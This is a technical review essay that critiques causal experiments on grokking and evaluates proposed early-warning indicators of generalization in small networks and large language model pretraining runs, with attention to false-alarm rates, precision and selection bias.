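The case that curvature is necessary for grokking rests on the projection and penalty experiments. In the modular-arithmetic version, Xu splits the gradient g into a part inside the learned subspace and a part outside it, and weakens the outside part:

g → g_inside + (1 − s) g_outside

The subspace has 16 dimensions, in a network with about 290,000 weights. At full strength (s = 1), none of the 12 runs grokked. But random subspaces of the same size also prevented grokking at full strength, and Xu explains that confining the network to any 16 directions is too restrictive. This result is therefore weak evidence about curvature, since the network could hardly learn anything.

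Intermediate projection strengths look more informative. At s = 0.75, projection onto the learned subspace delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, or 20 to 25%, while random projections at intermediate strengths changed the grokking step by fewer than 50. Xu concludes that the effect is specific to the learned directions.

The optimizer could explain the difference more simply. A random 16-dimensional subspace contains less than 1% of a typical gradient's length. At s = 0.75, a random projection therefore shrinks nearly the whole gradient to a quarter of its size and barely changes its direction. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the network's steps stay almost the same. The learned subspace probably contains much more of the gradient, so projecting onto it also changes the direction of the steps. If so, the random projection disturbs training much less than the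 learned one does, and it is not a matched control.

Researchers could choose control subspaces that contain the same share of the gradient, for example by taking them from networks learning a different task. They could also start the projection at the first training step and see whether it slows memorization by 20 to 25% too. If it does, the delay in grokking may reflect slower learning in general.

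On SCAN, the penalty prevented grokking while projection only delayed it, even though Xu describes the penalty as the softer form of suppression. This suggests that at least one of them does more than reduce the defect. The modular-arithmetic paper describes only projections and kicks as interventions, so the source of the penalty result for that task is also unclear.

Together, the suppression experiments show that these networks need gradient components outside a small subspace to grok on time, but not that the components matter because they create curvature.

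### Penalizing complexity

DeMoss and colleagues pushed a complexity measure down. They added to the training loss a penalty β · H_svd, with β = 0.1 and

H_svd = −Σ s_i log s_i

where s_i is the i-th singular value of a weight matrix divided by the sum of them all. This is also a spectral entropy, but it measures the weights, whereas Truong and colleagues measure activations. The effective rank is e^H_svd, so a matrix with 128 equal singular values has an effective rank of 128. Reducing that to 10 would lower the penalty by 0.1 × ln 12.8, or about 0.25. That is a strong incentive once a network has memorized its training data and has almost no training error left to reduce.

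Of all the methods tested, the penalty produced networks with the lowest effective rank and the smallest compressed size. These networks grokked on all four arithmetic tasks, unlike the unregularized networks. DeMoss and colleagues say their method causes grokking.

However, the method combines the penalty with weight decay and random noise added to the weights at each step. The noise prevents the network from storing information in very fine detail. Networks with weight decay alone also grokked, so the penalty was not necessary. The paper gives no figures for how far the penalty shifted the grokking step. To find out, a researcher would keep the noise and weight decay fixed and vary only β, including β = 0.

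This experiment and the mixing experiment can't be treated as opposite directions of a single experiment, even though one pushes an entropy down and the other tries to keep one up. Truong and colleagues point out that a network can reorganize its activations without a matching change in the singular values of its weights.

### A wrong structure as the sham

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, ran the experiment with the best sham change. It manipulates how a network groups its activations while it learns addition modulo 97. An extra loss term pulls together the activations of questions in the same group and pushes the others apart. Howe kept the form of this term and the distribution of group sizes the same, used the same range of strengths, and changed only the grouping:

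- **True grouping:** questions with the same value of a + b, and so the same answer.
- **Coherent but wrong grouping:** questions with the same value of a − b.
- **Random grouping:** a fixed random assignment, which the network can only memorize.

Without the extra term, all ten runs generalized within the 50,000-epoch limit. So did 22 of the 30 runs with the true grouping and 14 of the 15 with the wrong grouping, but none of the 20 with the random grouping. Many of these runs share seeds at different strengths, so they are not fully independent, but the contrast with the random grouping is too large for that to matter much.

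The a − b grouping is a valuable control because it is wrong for the task but still has a pattern the network can learn. If the only control were the random grouping, the extra term could have done harm only because the network had to memorize an arbitrary list. At the highest strength, the random grouping in fact delayed even the fitting of the training data, to about epoch 10,000 to 15,000.

Howe attributes the success of the wrong grouping to the features it needs. A network can represent both a + b and a − b by combining the same waves over the individual numbers in different ways. A companion paper tests this explanation with groups based on bands of magnitude, which are coherent but don't suit those waves. Only 1 of 15 runs generalized. Generalization seems to depend on whether the grouping encourages features that the addition circuit can use.

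The evidence on timing is more mixed. At the highest strength, six of ten runs with the true grouping generalized faster than the same seed without it, by up to 2.75 times, but two did not generalize within the limit. At the two lower strengths, the median run was 17 to 22% slower than its baseline. The wrong grouping slowed the median run at all three strengths, though at least one run was faster than its baseline. These structures have a clearer effect on whether a network generalizes within the limit than on the grokking delay, which they control according to Howe's title.

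The extra term also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. When Howe imposed the same norms on ordinary training, none of 15 runs generalized, so the higher norm can't explain why the true grouping works. With the true grouping and the norm held at 45, all ten runs generalized, at a median of 8.6 times the baseline speed. A low norm alone could account for much of that speed-up, and none of the reported conditions combines a norm of 45 with ordinary training.

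The same design could test other complexity measures. Howe did not report spectral entropy, but a network that sorted its activations into 97 tight random groups might have about the same entropy as one that sorted them by answer. If entropy fell equally far under both groupings but only the networks with the true grouping generalized, the fall in entropy could not be the cause.

### What the experiments changed

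| Experiment | Moved | Held fixed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, neural collapse | Clusters loosened on CIFAR-10 | Training settings; flatness stayed level | Networks with 94% accuracy; timing of grokking |
| Han and colleagues, flatness | Upper bound on κ raised almost to its ceiling | Length of last-layer activations; cap on last-layer weights | Whether low confidence did the harm; effect of removing the term alone |
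| Truong and colleagues, mixing | Activations mixed; entropy reportedly kept higher | Weight norm, in one of two groups | Effect of noise without a change in entropy; other strengths |
| Xu, boosting | Weights kicked, or noise added | Starting weights; size of kick, on modular arithmetic only | Random kicks on SCAN and Dyck; how far the defect moved |
| Xu, suppression | Gradient outside a learned subspace weakened | Starting weights; number of dimensions in the random control | Whether the change slows all learning |
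| DeMoss and colleagues, complexity penalty | Effective rank of weight matrices lowered | Weight decay, in one comparison | Effect of the penalty without added noise; shift in the grokking step |
| Howe, grouping | Grouping of activations | Form of the loss, strengths and group sizes | Other tasks; speed at a low norm without the extra loss |

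## Turning an indicator into an alarm

A measure can give useful warning of generalization without causing it, as a barometer does for storms. Someone watching a run on the plateau doesn't know whether it will ever grok, so a useful alarm also has to stay quiet in runs that never generalize.

Suppose 10 of 100 runs grok at about step 10,000, and an alarm goes off in 90 of the 100, chosen at random, at a random point in the first 5,000 steps. A researcher who studies only the 10 runs that grok will probably find that the alarm went off in about nine of them, at least 5,000 steps before grokking. But across all 100 runs, grokking follows only about nine of the 90 alarms, so a run with an alarm is no more likely to grok than a run without one.

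Averaging the lead over correct alarms alone flatters a detector further, because late and missing alarms drop out.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose seven runs each get a score, such as the highest value a measure reached. The three runs that grokked scored 12, 9 and 5, and the other four scored 10, 6, 3 and 2. The table shows how an alarm would perform at two thresholds.

| Quantity | Meaning | Threshold of 8 | Threshold of 4 |
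|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of grokking runs with an alarm before grokking | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of non-grokking runs with an alarm | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Precision | Share of alarms that grokking follows | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |

A lower threshold detects the third grokking run but adds another false alarm. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the share of pairs, each with one grokking and one non-grokking run, in which the grokking run has the higher score. Here the AUROC is 9 of 12 pairs, or 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

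Precision also depends on the base rate π, the share of all runs that grok. With detection rate D and false-alarm rate F,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

An alarm multiplies the odds of grokking by D/F. If D and F are equal, it changes nothing.

### An alarm based on the network's confidence

The most complete test of a grokking alarm comes from *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, by Wang, Ying and Kanamori. Every two steps, they give the network the same 100 training questions and record the log of the probability it assigns to each correct answer. They summarize these 100 numbers by 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. This keeps information that an average would lose, such as whether a few correct answers have much lower probabilities than the rest.

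They then model how the quantiles change. Let ξ(t) be a vector that stacks several successive sets of quantiles. In each window of 500 steps, they fit a matrix A so that

ξ(t+1) ≈ A ξ(t)

They keep the matrix's main patterns of change, run this simplified model forward from the start of the window, and compare its path ξ̂(t) with the real one:

residual = √( Σ‖ξ(t) − ξ̂(t)‖² / Σ‖ξ(t)‖² )

The residual is close to zero while the network's confidence follows a simple linear pattern, and rises when the confidence departs from that pattern. The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two windows in a row. With a baseline of 0.03, for example, the threshold is 0.3. The calculation needs no test questions and no knowledge of the finished circuit.

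Wang and colleagues tested the alarm on 17 runs of addition modulo 97 with new seeds. Each run lasted up to 6,000 steps, and five grokked. The AUROC was 0.93. The alarm went off before grokking in four of the five grokking runs, a detection rate of 0.80, and in six of the other 12, a false-alarm rate of 0.50. The median lead of the correct alarms was 1,068 steps, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426.

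Four correct and six false alarms give a precision of 40%, compared with a base rate of 29%. An alarm that went off in 10 randomly chosen runs out of the 17 would catch at least four of the five grokking runs about 28% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the rule does better than chance.

At the same rates, the alarm would be almost worthless if only 1 run in 100 grokked. Among 10,000 runs, it would go off in 80 of the 100 that grok and 4,950 of the 9,900 that don't, for a precision of 1.6%. The next table gives the same calculation for the other two thresholds, which require only one window above the limit.

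| Rule | Detected | False alarms | Precision in this test | Precision if 1 in 100 grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% | 1.1% |
| 10 times baseline, twice running | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% | 1.6% |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% | 1.6% |

The strictest rule has half the detection rate and half the false-alarm rate of the middle one. An alarm from either rule therefore multiplies the odds of grokking by 1.6, and the two rules have the same precision at any base rate. An alarm from the loosest rule multiplies the odds by only 1.09, because that rule goes off in nearly every run.

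If 1 run in 100 groks and a detector catches 80% of those runs, it can raise false alarms on only about 0.8% of non-grokking runs for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 370 non-grokking runs with no false alarms.

### Why the AUROC looks so much better

An AUROC of 0.93 suggests a much better alarm than a precision of 40% does. Five grokking runs and 12 others form 60 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.93 means that 56 of them are in the right order. Under the middle rule, one grokking run had no alarm before grokking, while six non-grokking runs had one. If the AUROC used the same information as the alarm, the six pairs that match the missed run with each of those six would be in the wrong order, and the AUROC could be at most 0.90. The strictest rule misses three grokking runs and raises three false alarms, so nine pairs would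 be in the wrong order and the maximum would be 0.85.

This is probably because the AUROC scores each run as a whole, including what happens after grokking. In a related set of runs with weight decay (λ) at 1, the residual peaked at about step 4,370 on average, roughly 1,000 steps after the networks grokked. A high residual at that point helps identify a run that has already grokked, but it gives no advance warning. An AUROC for an early-warning signal should come from a landmark analysis, which uses only readings up to a chosen step and excludes runs that have grokked by then.

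The weight norm is a more extreme case. In a comparison of 22 runs, the highest total norm in each run gave an AUROC of 0.98. Wang and colleagues then used one group of seeds to set an alarm threshold for each signal, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.50, and applied the thresholds to nine runs with other seeds. The norm triggered no alarms in those runs, while the residual triggered alarms in three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of about 274 steps.

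The residual's AUROC also depends on how each run is scored. It fell to 0.41, worse than guessing, when the score was the highest residual in the run. Networks without weight decay reached the highest residuals, although they did not grok within the 6,000 steps.

### Late alarms and longer runs

The grokking run that the middle rule missed did set off the alarm, but too late. Including it cuts the median lead from 1,068 steps to 574 and lowers the bottom of the interval to −226. The two medians and intervals are consistent with five leads of −226, 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps. If these are the leads, the published interval for correct alarms runs from the shortest to the longest of the four positive leads.

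The share of non-grokking runs with a false alarm depends on how long the runs last. If false alarms come at a constant rate per step and half of these runs have one within 6,000 steps, 75% will have one within 12,000 steps and 99.9% within 60,000. The comparison somewhat understates the detector's performance, because grokking runs had only about 3,400 steps in which to set off a correct alarm. At the same rate, about 32% of non-grokking runs would have a false alarm in that time, instead of 50%.

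Some alarms may also count as false only because training stopped before the network grokked. Wang and colleagues report that some networks without weight decay generalized after more than 500,000 steps. An alarm in such a run would count as false if training stopped at 6,000 steps. An alarm that comes hundreds of thousands of steps early is also of little use, so researchers need to state a time limit for each alarm, such as "this network will grok within 2,000 steps".

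### Weight decay as a competing alarm

The 17 test runs differed in weight decay. The experiments used λ values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, but Wang and colleagues left out the runs at λ = 2 because they generalized early. Four seeds at each of the other four settings make 16 runs, and the seventeenth appears to be an extra trial run at λ = 1. All nine λ = 1 runs in the full collection grokked, so the counts imply that the five test runs that grokked all had λ = 1 and the other 12 had lower values.

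If so, the weight-decay setting alone separates the two groups perfectly. A rule that predicts grokking whenever λ is 1 would have a detection rate of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0 and an AUROC of 1, and it would make that prediction before the first training step. The residual adds information only if it predicts which runs with the same λ will grok, and this test can't show that it does.

In a second group of 16 runs with different seeds, the residual alarm never went off, although five of the runs grokked. Across both groups, it caught 4 of 10 grokking runs and gave false alarms in 6 of the 23 runs that didn't grok. Only four runs in the second group should have had λ = 1, so the weight-decay rule would have caught four of the five grokking runs there.

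Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second group gives no support for their choice of threshold. One possible reason is that the rule can work only in runs with a low baseline. Residuals at λ = 1 peaked at about 0.63 on average, so a run with a baseline much above 0.06 would rarely exceed ten times its baseline.

Halving the learning rate when the alarm went off did not reliably make grokking happen earlier than halving it at step 4,000 or at a random step. One of the ten runs with the alarm failed to grok, while none failed under the other two schedules. That single failure could be chance, but the experiment gives no reason to expect this use of the alarm to help.

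### Entropy that falls without generalization

Truong and colleagues studied spectral entropy in ten main runs, all of which grokked. So these runs can't provide a false-alarm rate, and any alarm that came before grokking in them would have a precision of 100%.

A multilayer perceptron trained on addition modulo 41 memorized its training data within 500 steps. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold of 0.609, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task also crossed the threshold and grokked at about step 1,600.

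An alarm at 0.609 would have gone off in both networks. Truong and colleagues suggest that training can stop within 1,000 steps of the crossing, which saves 86% of the planned training in their setting. Stopping the perceptron then would have saved computing time but left a network that could answer almost no new questions.

The onset rule based on a fast fall in entropy might have done better. It requires a drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, and the perceptron's entropy fell by an average of about 0.008 per 1,000 steps over the whole run. But if most of the fall happened early, this rule would have gone off too.

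A second measurement, the correlation between the main directions of the activations and the waves that solve modular addition, did separate the two networks. It never exceeded about 0.05 in the perceptron, but grew in the transformer after the transition. Requiring both low entropy and a high correlation would have prevented this false alarm, but researchers can use this test only when they already know the task's solution. The correlation also grew too late to warn of the transition.

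### Would the curvature alarm go off in failed runs?

The commutator defect also grows in networks that never grok. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu trained networks on six operations, all with λ = 1. The networks trained on two of these, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab modulo 97, never grokked, but their defect still grew to 30–50 times its early baseline.

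The onset rule requires the defect to exceed both ten times its baseline and an absolute floor of 20. The failed runs easily met the first condition, but whether they met the second depends on the baseline. The largest growth, 47-fold, takes the defect past 20 only if the baseline is above 0.43, and 30-fold growth does so only if the baseline is above 0.67. Xu describes the onset as necessary for grokking but not predictive of which operations will grok, which suggests that at least some of the failed runs met both conditions.

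With three seeds per operation, there were 12 grokking runs and six failed ones. The rule went off before grokking in all 12, but its precision depends on how often it also went off in the failed runs. If it went off in none of them, its precision was 100%. If it went off in all six, its precision was 12 of 18, which is the base rate, and the alarm was useless for predicting which runs would grok.

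A higher threshold might help. In grokking runs, the defect grew to at least 513 times its baseline, so a threshold of 100 times baseline would separate every grokking run from every failed one by the end of training. However, Xu found that the two groups' curves overlap early on. One could check the existing logs to see whether the grokking runs cross that threshold soon enough to give a warning.

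The label "never grokked" also covers runs that learned something. Xu reports only that no failed operation exceeded 78% test accuracy, while guessing gives about 1%. If some of these runs came close to 78%, the defect may have been responding to partial generalization, and an alarm meant to detect partial generalization would count those runs differently.

Networks trained without weight decay on the four operations that can be grokked showed similar growth in the defect. In a set of 12 such runs, one grokked late, at step 41,700. If training had stopped at step 40,000, that run would have counted as a failure to grok, and any alarm during it would have counted as false.

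A false positive is an alarm in a run that doesn't grok, so the false-positive count for Dyck and SCAN should be the number of the six control runs without weight decay that met the onset rule. Xu instead reports no false positives because none of the six grokked. The wider learning-rate sweeps on these tasks each included one run that failed to grok, and the published lists of onsets omit both runs.

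The learning-rate sweep on modular arithmetic has enough runs to estimate both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of the onset rule. Of its 72 grokking runs, 43 entered the fit of lead times, a detection rate of about 60%. The sweep also contains 36 runs on the two operations that never grok, and applying the onset rule to those would give the false-alarm rate.

### Studying only the systems that changed

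Ecologists faced this problem earlier, when they looked for signs that a lake was about to fill with algae or that a coral reef was about to collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) noted that researchers often must rely on historical records because such systems are hard to manipulate. Choosing records because they contain a collapse is different from watching a system whose future is unknown.

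The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the probability that an innocent person matches the evidence with the probability that a person who matches is innocent. If 1 person in 1,000 has the blood type found at a crime scene, a city of a million contains about 1,000 such people, so a match alone is weak evidence of guilt. Similarly, most collapses can follow a warning even when few warnings lead to a collapse.

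Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that shifted purely by chance, with no gradual loss of stability beforehand. When they selected only the simulations that had shifted, common warning statistics gave too many false positives. A system that crosses a boundary by chance usually has to drift towards it first. This drift can look like a loss of stability in records chosen because they end in a crossing.

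Selection can therefore create an apparent trend before the event, as well as hide false alarms. In grokking, a researcher who trains many seeds and analyses only those that generalized could see a similar trend in a measure that fluctuates together with test accuracy. This bias matters most where chance decides which seeds grok, and less in the standard addition task, where nearly every run groks.

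Warning signals can also miss real transitions. Boettiger (2012), in *prosecutors fallacy*, describes work by Perretti and Munch in which ordinary levels of noise stopped warning signals from working when they should have. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) argues more broadly for checking warnings against an explicit model of the system. Variance, a common warning sign, can rise when no transition is coming and fail to rise when one is, and some sudden transitions may have no warning signs at all. Boettiger and Hastings returned to chance transitions in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013).

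These results show why a few successful examples prove little. According to *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, researchers usually report grokking from single training runs. Grokking may still be predictable, since a network under steady weight decay may change much more regularly than a lake.

Grokking researchers can avoid the selection problem more easily than ecologists, who may have only one record of one lake. They could train 200 networks with the same settings, chosen so that about half the networks grok within a fixed limit, and use 100 of the runs to set the alarm. They could then measure the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the full range of lead times on the other 100. At five minutes a run, this would take about 17 hours on one graphics card.

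## Monitoring larger training runs

Researchers can train a small model on modular addition 200 times, but a company usually trains a large language model once, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate across seeds. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. It sees most texts about once, so there is no small training set for it to fit first and no single memorization step. It also learns many skills at different times, and scheduled changes in the learning rate can themselves change a complexity measure.

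### Memorization without a memorization step

In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model with public pretraining checkpoints. They used ten checkpoints, about 120,000 steps apart. They took 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions in each of four domains (math, code, commonsense and chemistry).

A text counts as memorized from a given checkpoint if it meets two conditions there and at every later checkpoint:

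loss ≤ ε and |loss − final loss| ≤ δ

Li and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and chose ε so that 20 to 25% of each domain's texts were memorized before the final checkpoint.

This is much weaker than memorization in modular addition. For the chemistry texts, Li and colleagues tried values of ε from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of only 14%. The model may not have seen a text that counts as memorized. Some texts already count by step 5,000 of about 1.1 million, when a model making one pass has seen under 0.5% of its data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low loss on unseen text comes from combining what the model learned elsewhere, which earlier work might have called generalization.

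To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and gave it the test questions. They counted a question as learned from the first checkpoint after which the model got it wrong at most once. They then grouped texts by memorization step and questions by learning step, and paired the groups that were closest in meaning.

In math, the model memorized four groups of texts at steps 5,000, 125,000, 245,000 and 370,000, and learned the questions paired with them at steps 125,000, 490,000, 615,000 and 855,000, respectively. The delays range from 120,000 to 485,000 steps. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because each group of data has its own delay.

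The method makes the result look stronger than it is. The researchers grouped questions by the step at which accuracy jumped, so accuracy on each group is bound to jump at one step. The pairs also start from the earliest texts, and most of the question groups they could be paired with come later. If there were nine question groups, dated at the first nine checkpoints, random pairing would still make all four delays positive about 21% of the time.

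### Two measures of expert pathways

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A text's pathway is the list of experts that mainly process it in each layer.

The first measure compares the pathways of different texts. In each layer, Li and colleagues rank the experts by their average routing weight and keep experts from the top of the list until they account for 70% of the total weight. The edit distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and another uses 3, 2 and 5, that layer adds 1 to the distance.

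The second measure, pathway consistency, follows one text from layer to layer. The router holds a vector for each expert, and e_l is the average of these vectors in layer l, weighted by how much the text uses each expert. The measure is

C = 1 − average of [cos(e_l, e_(l+1)) / largest such cosine]

where the average covers all pairs of neighbouring layers. By this formula, a lower C means smoother routing. But Li and colleagues report that C rises with accuracy and conclude that smoother routing goes with better results. Both can be true only if they reversed the sign before calculating the correlations, so the direction of this measure is unclear.

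After memorization, the pathways of texts within a domain became more alike, mostly in the early layers, but less alike in the last layer. The table gives the correlation of each measure with benchmark accuracy.

| Measure | Math | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
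| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

A loss that tracked accuracy well would have a correlation near −1, so the pathway measures clearly do better than either loss.

### Do the pathways do better than a clock?

These correlations show that the measures track accuracy, but not that they lead it. Each correlation compares a measure with accuracy at the same checkpoint, and uses only checkpoints after accuracy has begun its sustained rise.

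The correlations also seem to rest on very few points. In math, both measures have a rank correlation of 0.9487 with accuracy, ignoring the sign. Five checkpoints give this value if two pairs have tied accuracies and the order is otherwise perfect. If accuracy never fell across those checkpoints, the step number would have the same correlation. Li and colleagues don't include elapsed steps as a baseline, so the correlations may only show that the measures drift as training goes on.

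They did test for some shared causes. OLMoE's training includes a term that encourages the router to use all its experts, which could have changed every pathway at once. But the distance between math texts and code texts fluctuated rather than falling steadily, which is decent evidence against a general drift. How evenly the router spread its choices explained only about 6% of the variance in edit distance. A separate drift within each domain remains possible. A model with 55 million parameters, trained from scratch, gave similar correlations, but again these were not compared with elapsed steps.

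Comparing skills could partly make up for the lack of additional seeds. Math and code improved only after the model had memorized many more texts than commonsense and chemistry required. If the edit distance forecasts generalization, applying the same onset rule to all four domains should rank them in the order they later improve. A random ranking would be right 1 time in 24. The test would need more closely spaced checkpoints, since a spacing of 120,000 steps can hide a long lead.

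As published, neither measure can be computed during training, because the choice of memorized texts depends on the final loss. A developer could avoid this by choosing a fixed set of texts beforehand.

### Is this grokking?

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt grokking's practical relevance partly because researchers usually have to enlarge the initial weights greatly to produce it outside algorithmic data. They add that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed. The OLMoE study is a possible counterexample, since the model's developers trained it in an ordinary way and it still improved on benchmarks after its loss had levelled off. But this counts as grokking only under a looser definition, which can class a text as memorized even if the model has never seen it.

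*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) makes two further criticisms of the OLMoE study. The OLMoE study fine-tunes each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone, and it defines grokking without a validation split.

Their own experiment is closer to the original design. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested whether each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. They called a sentence pair exposed if its key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. For five of six kinds of grammar, models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs before unexposed ones, and the gap was larger than in nearly all of 1,000 random splits of the same size.

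This is better evidence of a delay, but the random splits don't control for how common a phrase is. Common phrases are more likely to appear in the training text and may also be easier.

Muckatira and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the differences between the model's activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found that it rose after generalization. In modular addition, the rank of the embedding falls, so an alarm reused from that task and triggered by a fall in rank could be set to detect the wrong change.

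### The log-alignment ratio when data repeat

Shehper and Vaswani also tested the log-alignment ratio outside grokking, as a sign of overfitting. They trained ten language models with 3 billion parameters, five with the Adam optimizer and five with Muon. Each model trained on about 2 billion tokens. The datasets ranged from 200 million to 100 billion tokens, so the smallest repeated about 11 times and the largest never repeated.

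In the runs without repetition, the ratio rose from 0.5 to nearly 0.7 and then declined slowly. It declined faster in the runs that overfitted (those whose validation loss reached a minimum and then rose). The table gives the steepest decline over any 1,000-step window after the peak and marks the overfitted runs with an asterisk.

| Dataset size in tokens | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.0022 | 0.0036 |
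| 1.6 billion | 0.0022 | 0.0050 |
| 800 million | 0.0026 | 0.0061* |
| 400 million | 0.0059* | 0.0141* |
| 200 million | 0.0116* | 0.0258* |

An alarm at 0.003 would separate the Adam runs correctly but would go off in both Muon runs that did not overfit. An alarm at 0.0055 narrowly separates all ten runs, but only someone who had already seen the results would choose that threshold.

The rate of decline probably also depends on the learning rate, which fell towards zero in every run. In the most overfitted Muon run, the decline slowed to 0.0028 in the last window, slower than the early decline in the run without repetition, so someone who looked only at the end of training could mistake the overfitted model for a healthy one.

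Shehper and Vaswani also subtract each run's ratio from that of the 100-billion-token run with the same optimizer. This difference closely follows the gap between validation and training loss, but it requires a second run that doesn't overfit. They describe their evidence as correlational. The ratio's decline steepened before overfitting began, so the ratio may give a warning, but they have not yet used it to build an alarm with a stated lead time.

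### Generalization that disappears again

Networks can also lose the ability to generalize long after they have grokked. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer perceptron on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, without weight decay and with initial weights eight times the usual size. Test accuracy peaked around step 1 million and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

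Several measures that had tracked grokking did not reveal this collapse. The weight norm and the share of inactive neurons kept rising, as they had while the network was improving. A measure of the weights' entropy fell sharply, which earlier work had taken as a sign of generalization. A measure of circuit complexity stayed low, which was also supposed to be a good sign.

Prakash and Martin proposed the heavy-tail exponent α instead. For a weight matrix W with N rows, they calculate the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N and fit the density of the largest ones:

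density ∝ λ^(−α)

A lower α means very large eigenvalues are more common. In their theory, an α of 2 is ideal and anything lower indicates overfitting. The average α across two layers was 4.0 at step 100,000, 2.9 at the peak of test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. They described a fall below 2 as an early warning.

Their extended version, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), weakens this claim because α falls below 2 just after test accuracy drops, which makes α a lagging measure. The main signal is now the correlation trap. To find traps, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and look for eigenvalues much larger than a random matrix should have. Traps appeared as accuracy began to fall, so they are at best a coincident signature.

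Neither signal is reliable across settings. With slight weight decay, traps still appeared even though test accuracy fell only a little. In a transformer trained on modular addition, generalization also collapsed, but α rose above 2, so an alarm set for low values would not have gone off. Prakash and Martin found many layers with α below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss models and suggest that this may harm the models. They didn't test whether it does, so these readings could be false alarms.

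Large language models can lose and regain a skill much faster. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, a public 32-billion-parameter model, on simple sums in which the example answers ran 1, 2, 3. The model could either work out the next sum or continue the pattern. It scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable.

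Anyone forecasting that a model will acquire this skill therefore has to specify how long the skill must last. One test is also not enough to show that a model has a skill. When Wen and colleagues reversed the labels in two sets of film reviews, the correlation between accuracy on the two sets was only 0.43 across checkpoints.

### Forecasts on public checkpoints

Howe tested the previous-token head on public checkpoints from three families of language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. In all seven sets of checkpoints, the head formed before the model could continue a repeated passage. In OLMo-2, for example, the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the head but not the ability. The next reported checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, had both.

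These results support the order of events but can't show that the head predicts timing. All five Pythia models acquired the ability at the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, so a forecaster who always guessed that number would be right for all of them.

The head can also form in models that never learn induction. Howe built an artificial language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one, then trained ten models that had no opportunity to learn induction. The head formed in all ten, so using it alone as the signal produced ten false alarms. A rule that also requires an early improvement in copying produced none. In ordinary text, too, the previous word usually helps to predict the next, so the head alone would probably be an unreliable alarm for a large model.

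### What a reading costs

The curvature signal requires the most computation of these measures. Each of Xu's readings consists of five values, and each value takes four forward-backward passes through the network, so a reading takes 20 passes, compared with one for an ordinary training step. If the batches are the same size, a reading every 500 steps adds 4% to the computation, and one every 100 steps adds 20%.

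Spectral entropy takes much less computation on small models. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a full training step, so measuring it every 200 steps, as Truong and colleagues do, adds roughly 0.2% to training computation, plus a small eigenvalue calculation.

The entropy calculation needs more data in a wider network. If a layer has 4,096 activations, 512 examples can cover at most 512 directions, so the normalized entropy can't exceed log 512 / log 4,096, or 0.75. A language model can provide many more examples because each token counts as one, but a threshold from a layer of 128 activations would still need to be retested.

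The log-alignment ratio and the expert pathways use quantities that the forward pass already produces, so they need almost no extra compute. Held-out loss also needs little. In Shehper and Vaswani's experiments, one validation reading covers 2.6 million tokens, while 1,000 training steps cover 197 million. A reading every 1,000 steps would add about 0.4% to the training compute, since validation needs no backward pass.

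Benchmarks take more compute if each checkpoint needs fine-tuning first, as in the OLMoE study. Wen and colleagues avoid most of that compute by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the right and wrong answers. A new indicator has to give an earlier or more reliable warning than a direct test of this kind.

### Conditions for use

A developer would need five things from an indicator before relying on it in a large run:

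- It uses only data available at the time of the reading.
- Its threshold is fixed before the run starts.
- It still works when the learning rate, batch size or data mixture changes.
- Its false-alarm rate is known from runs in which the skill never appeared.
- It improves on forecasts from elapsed steps, loss curves and held-out tests.

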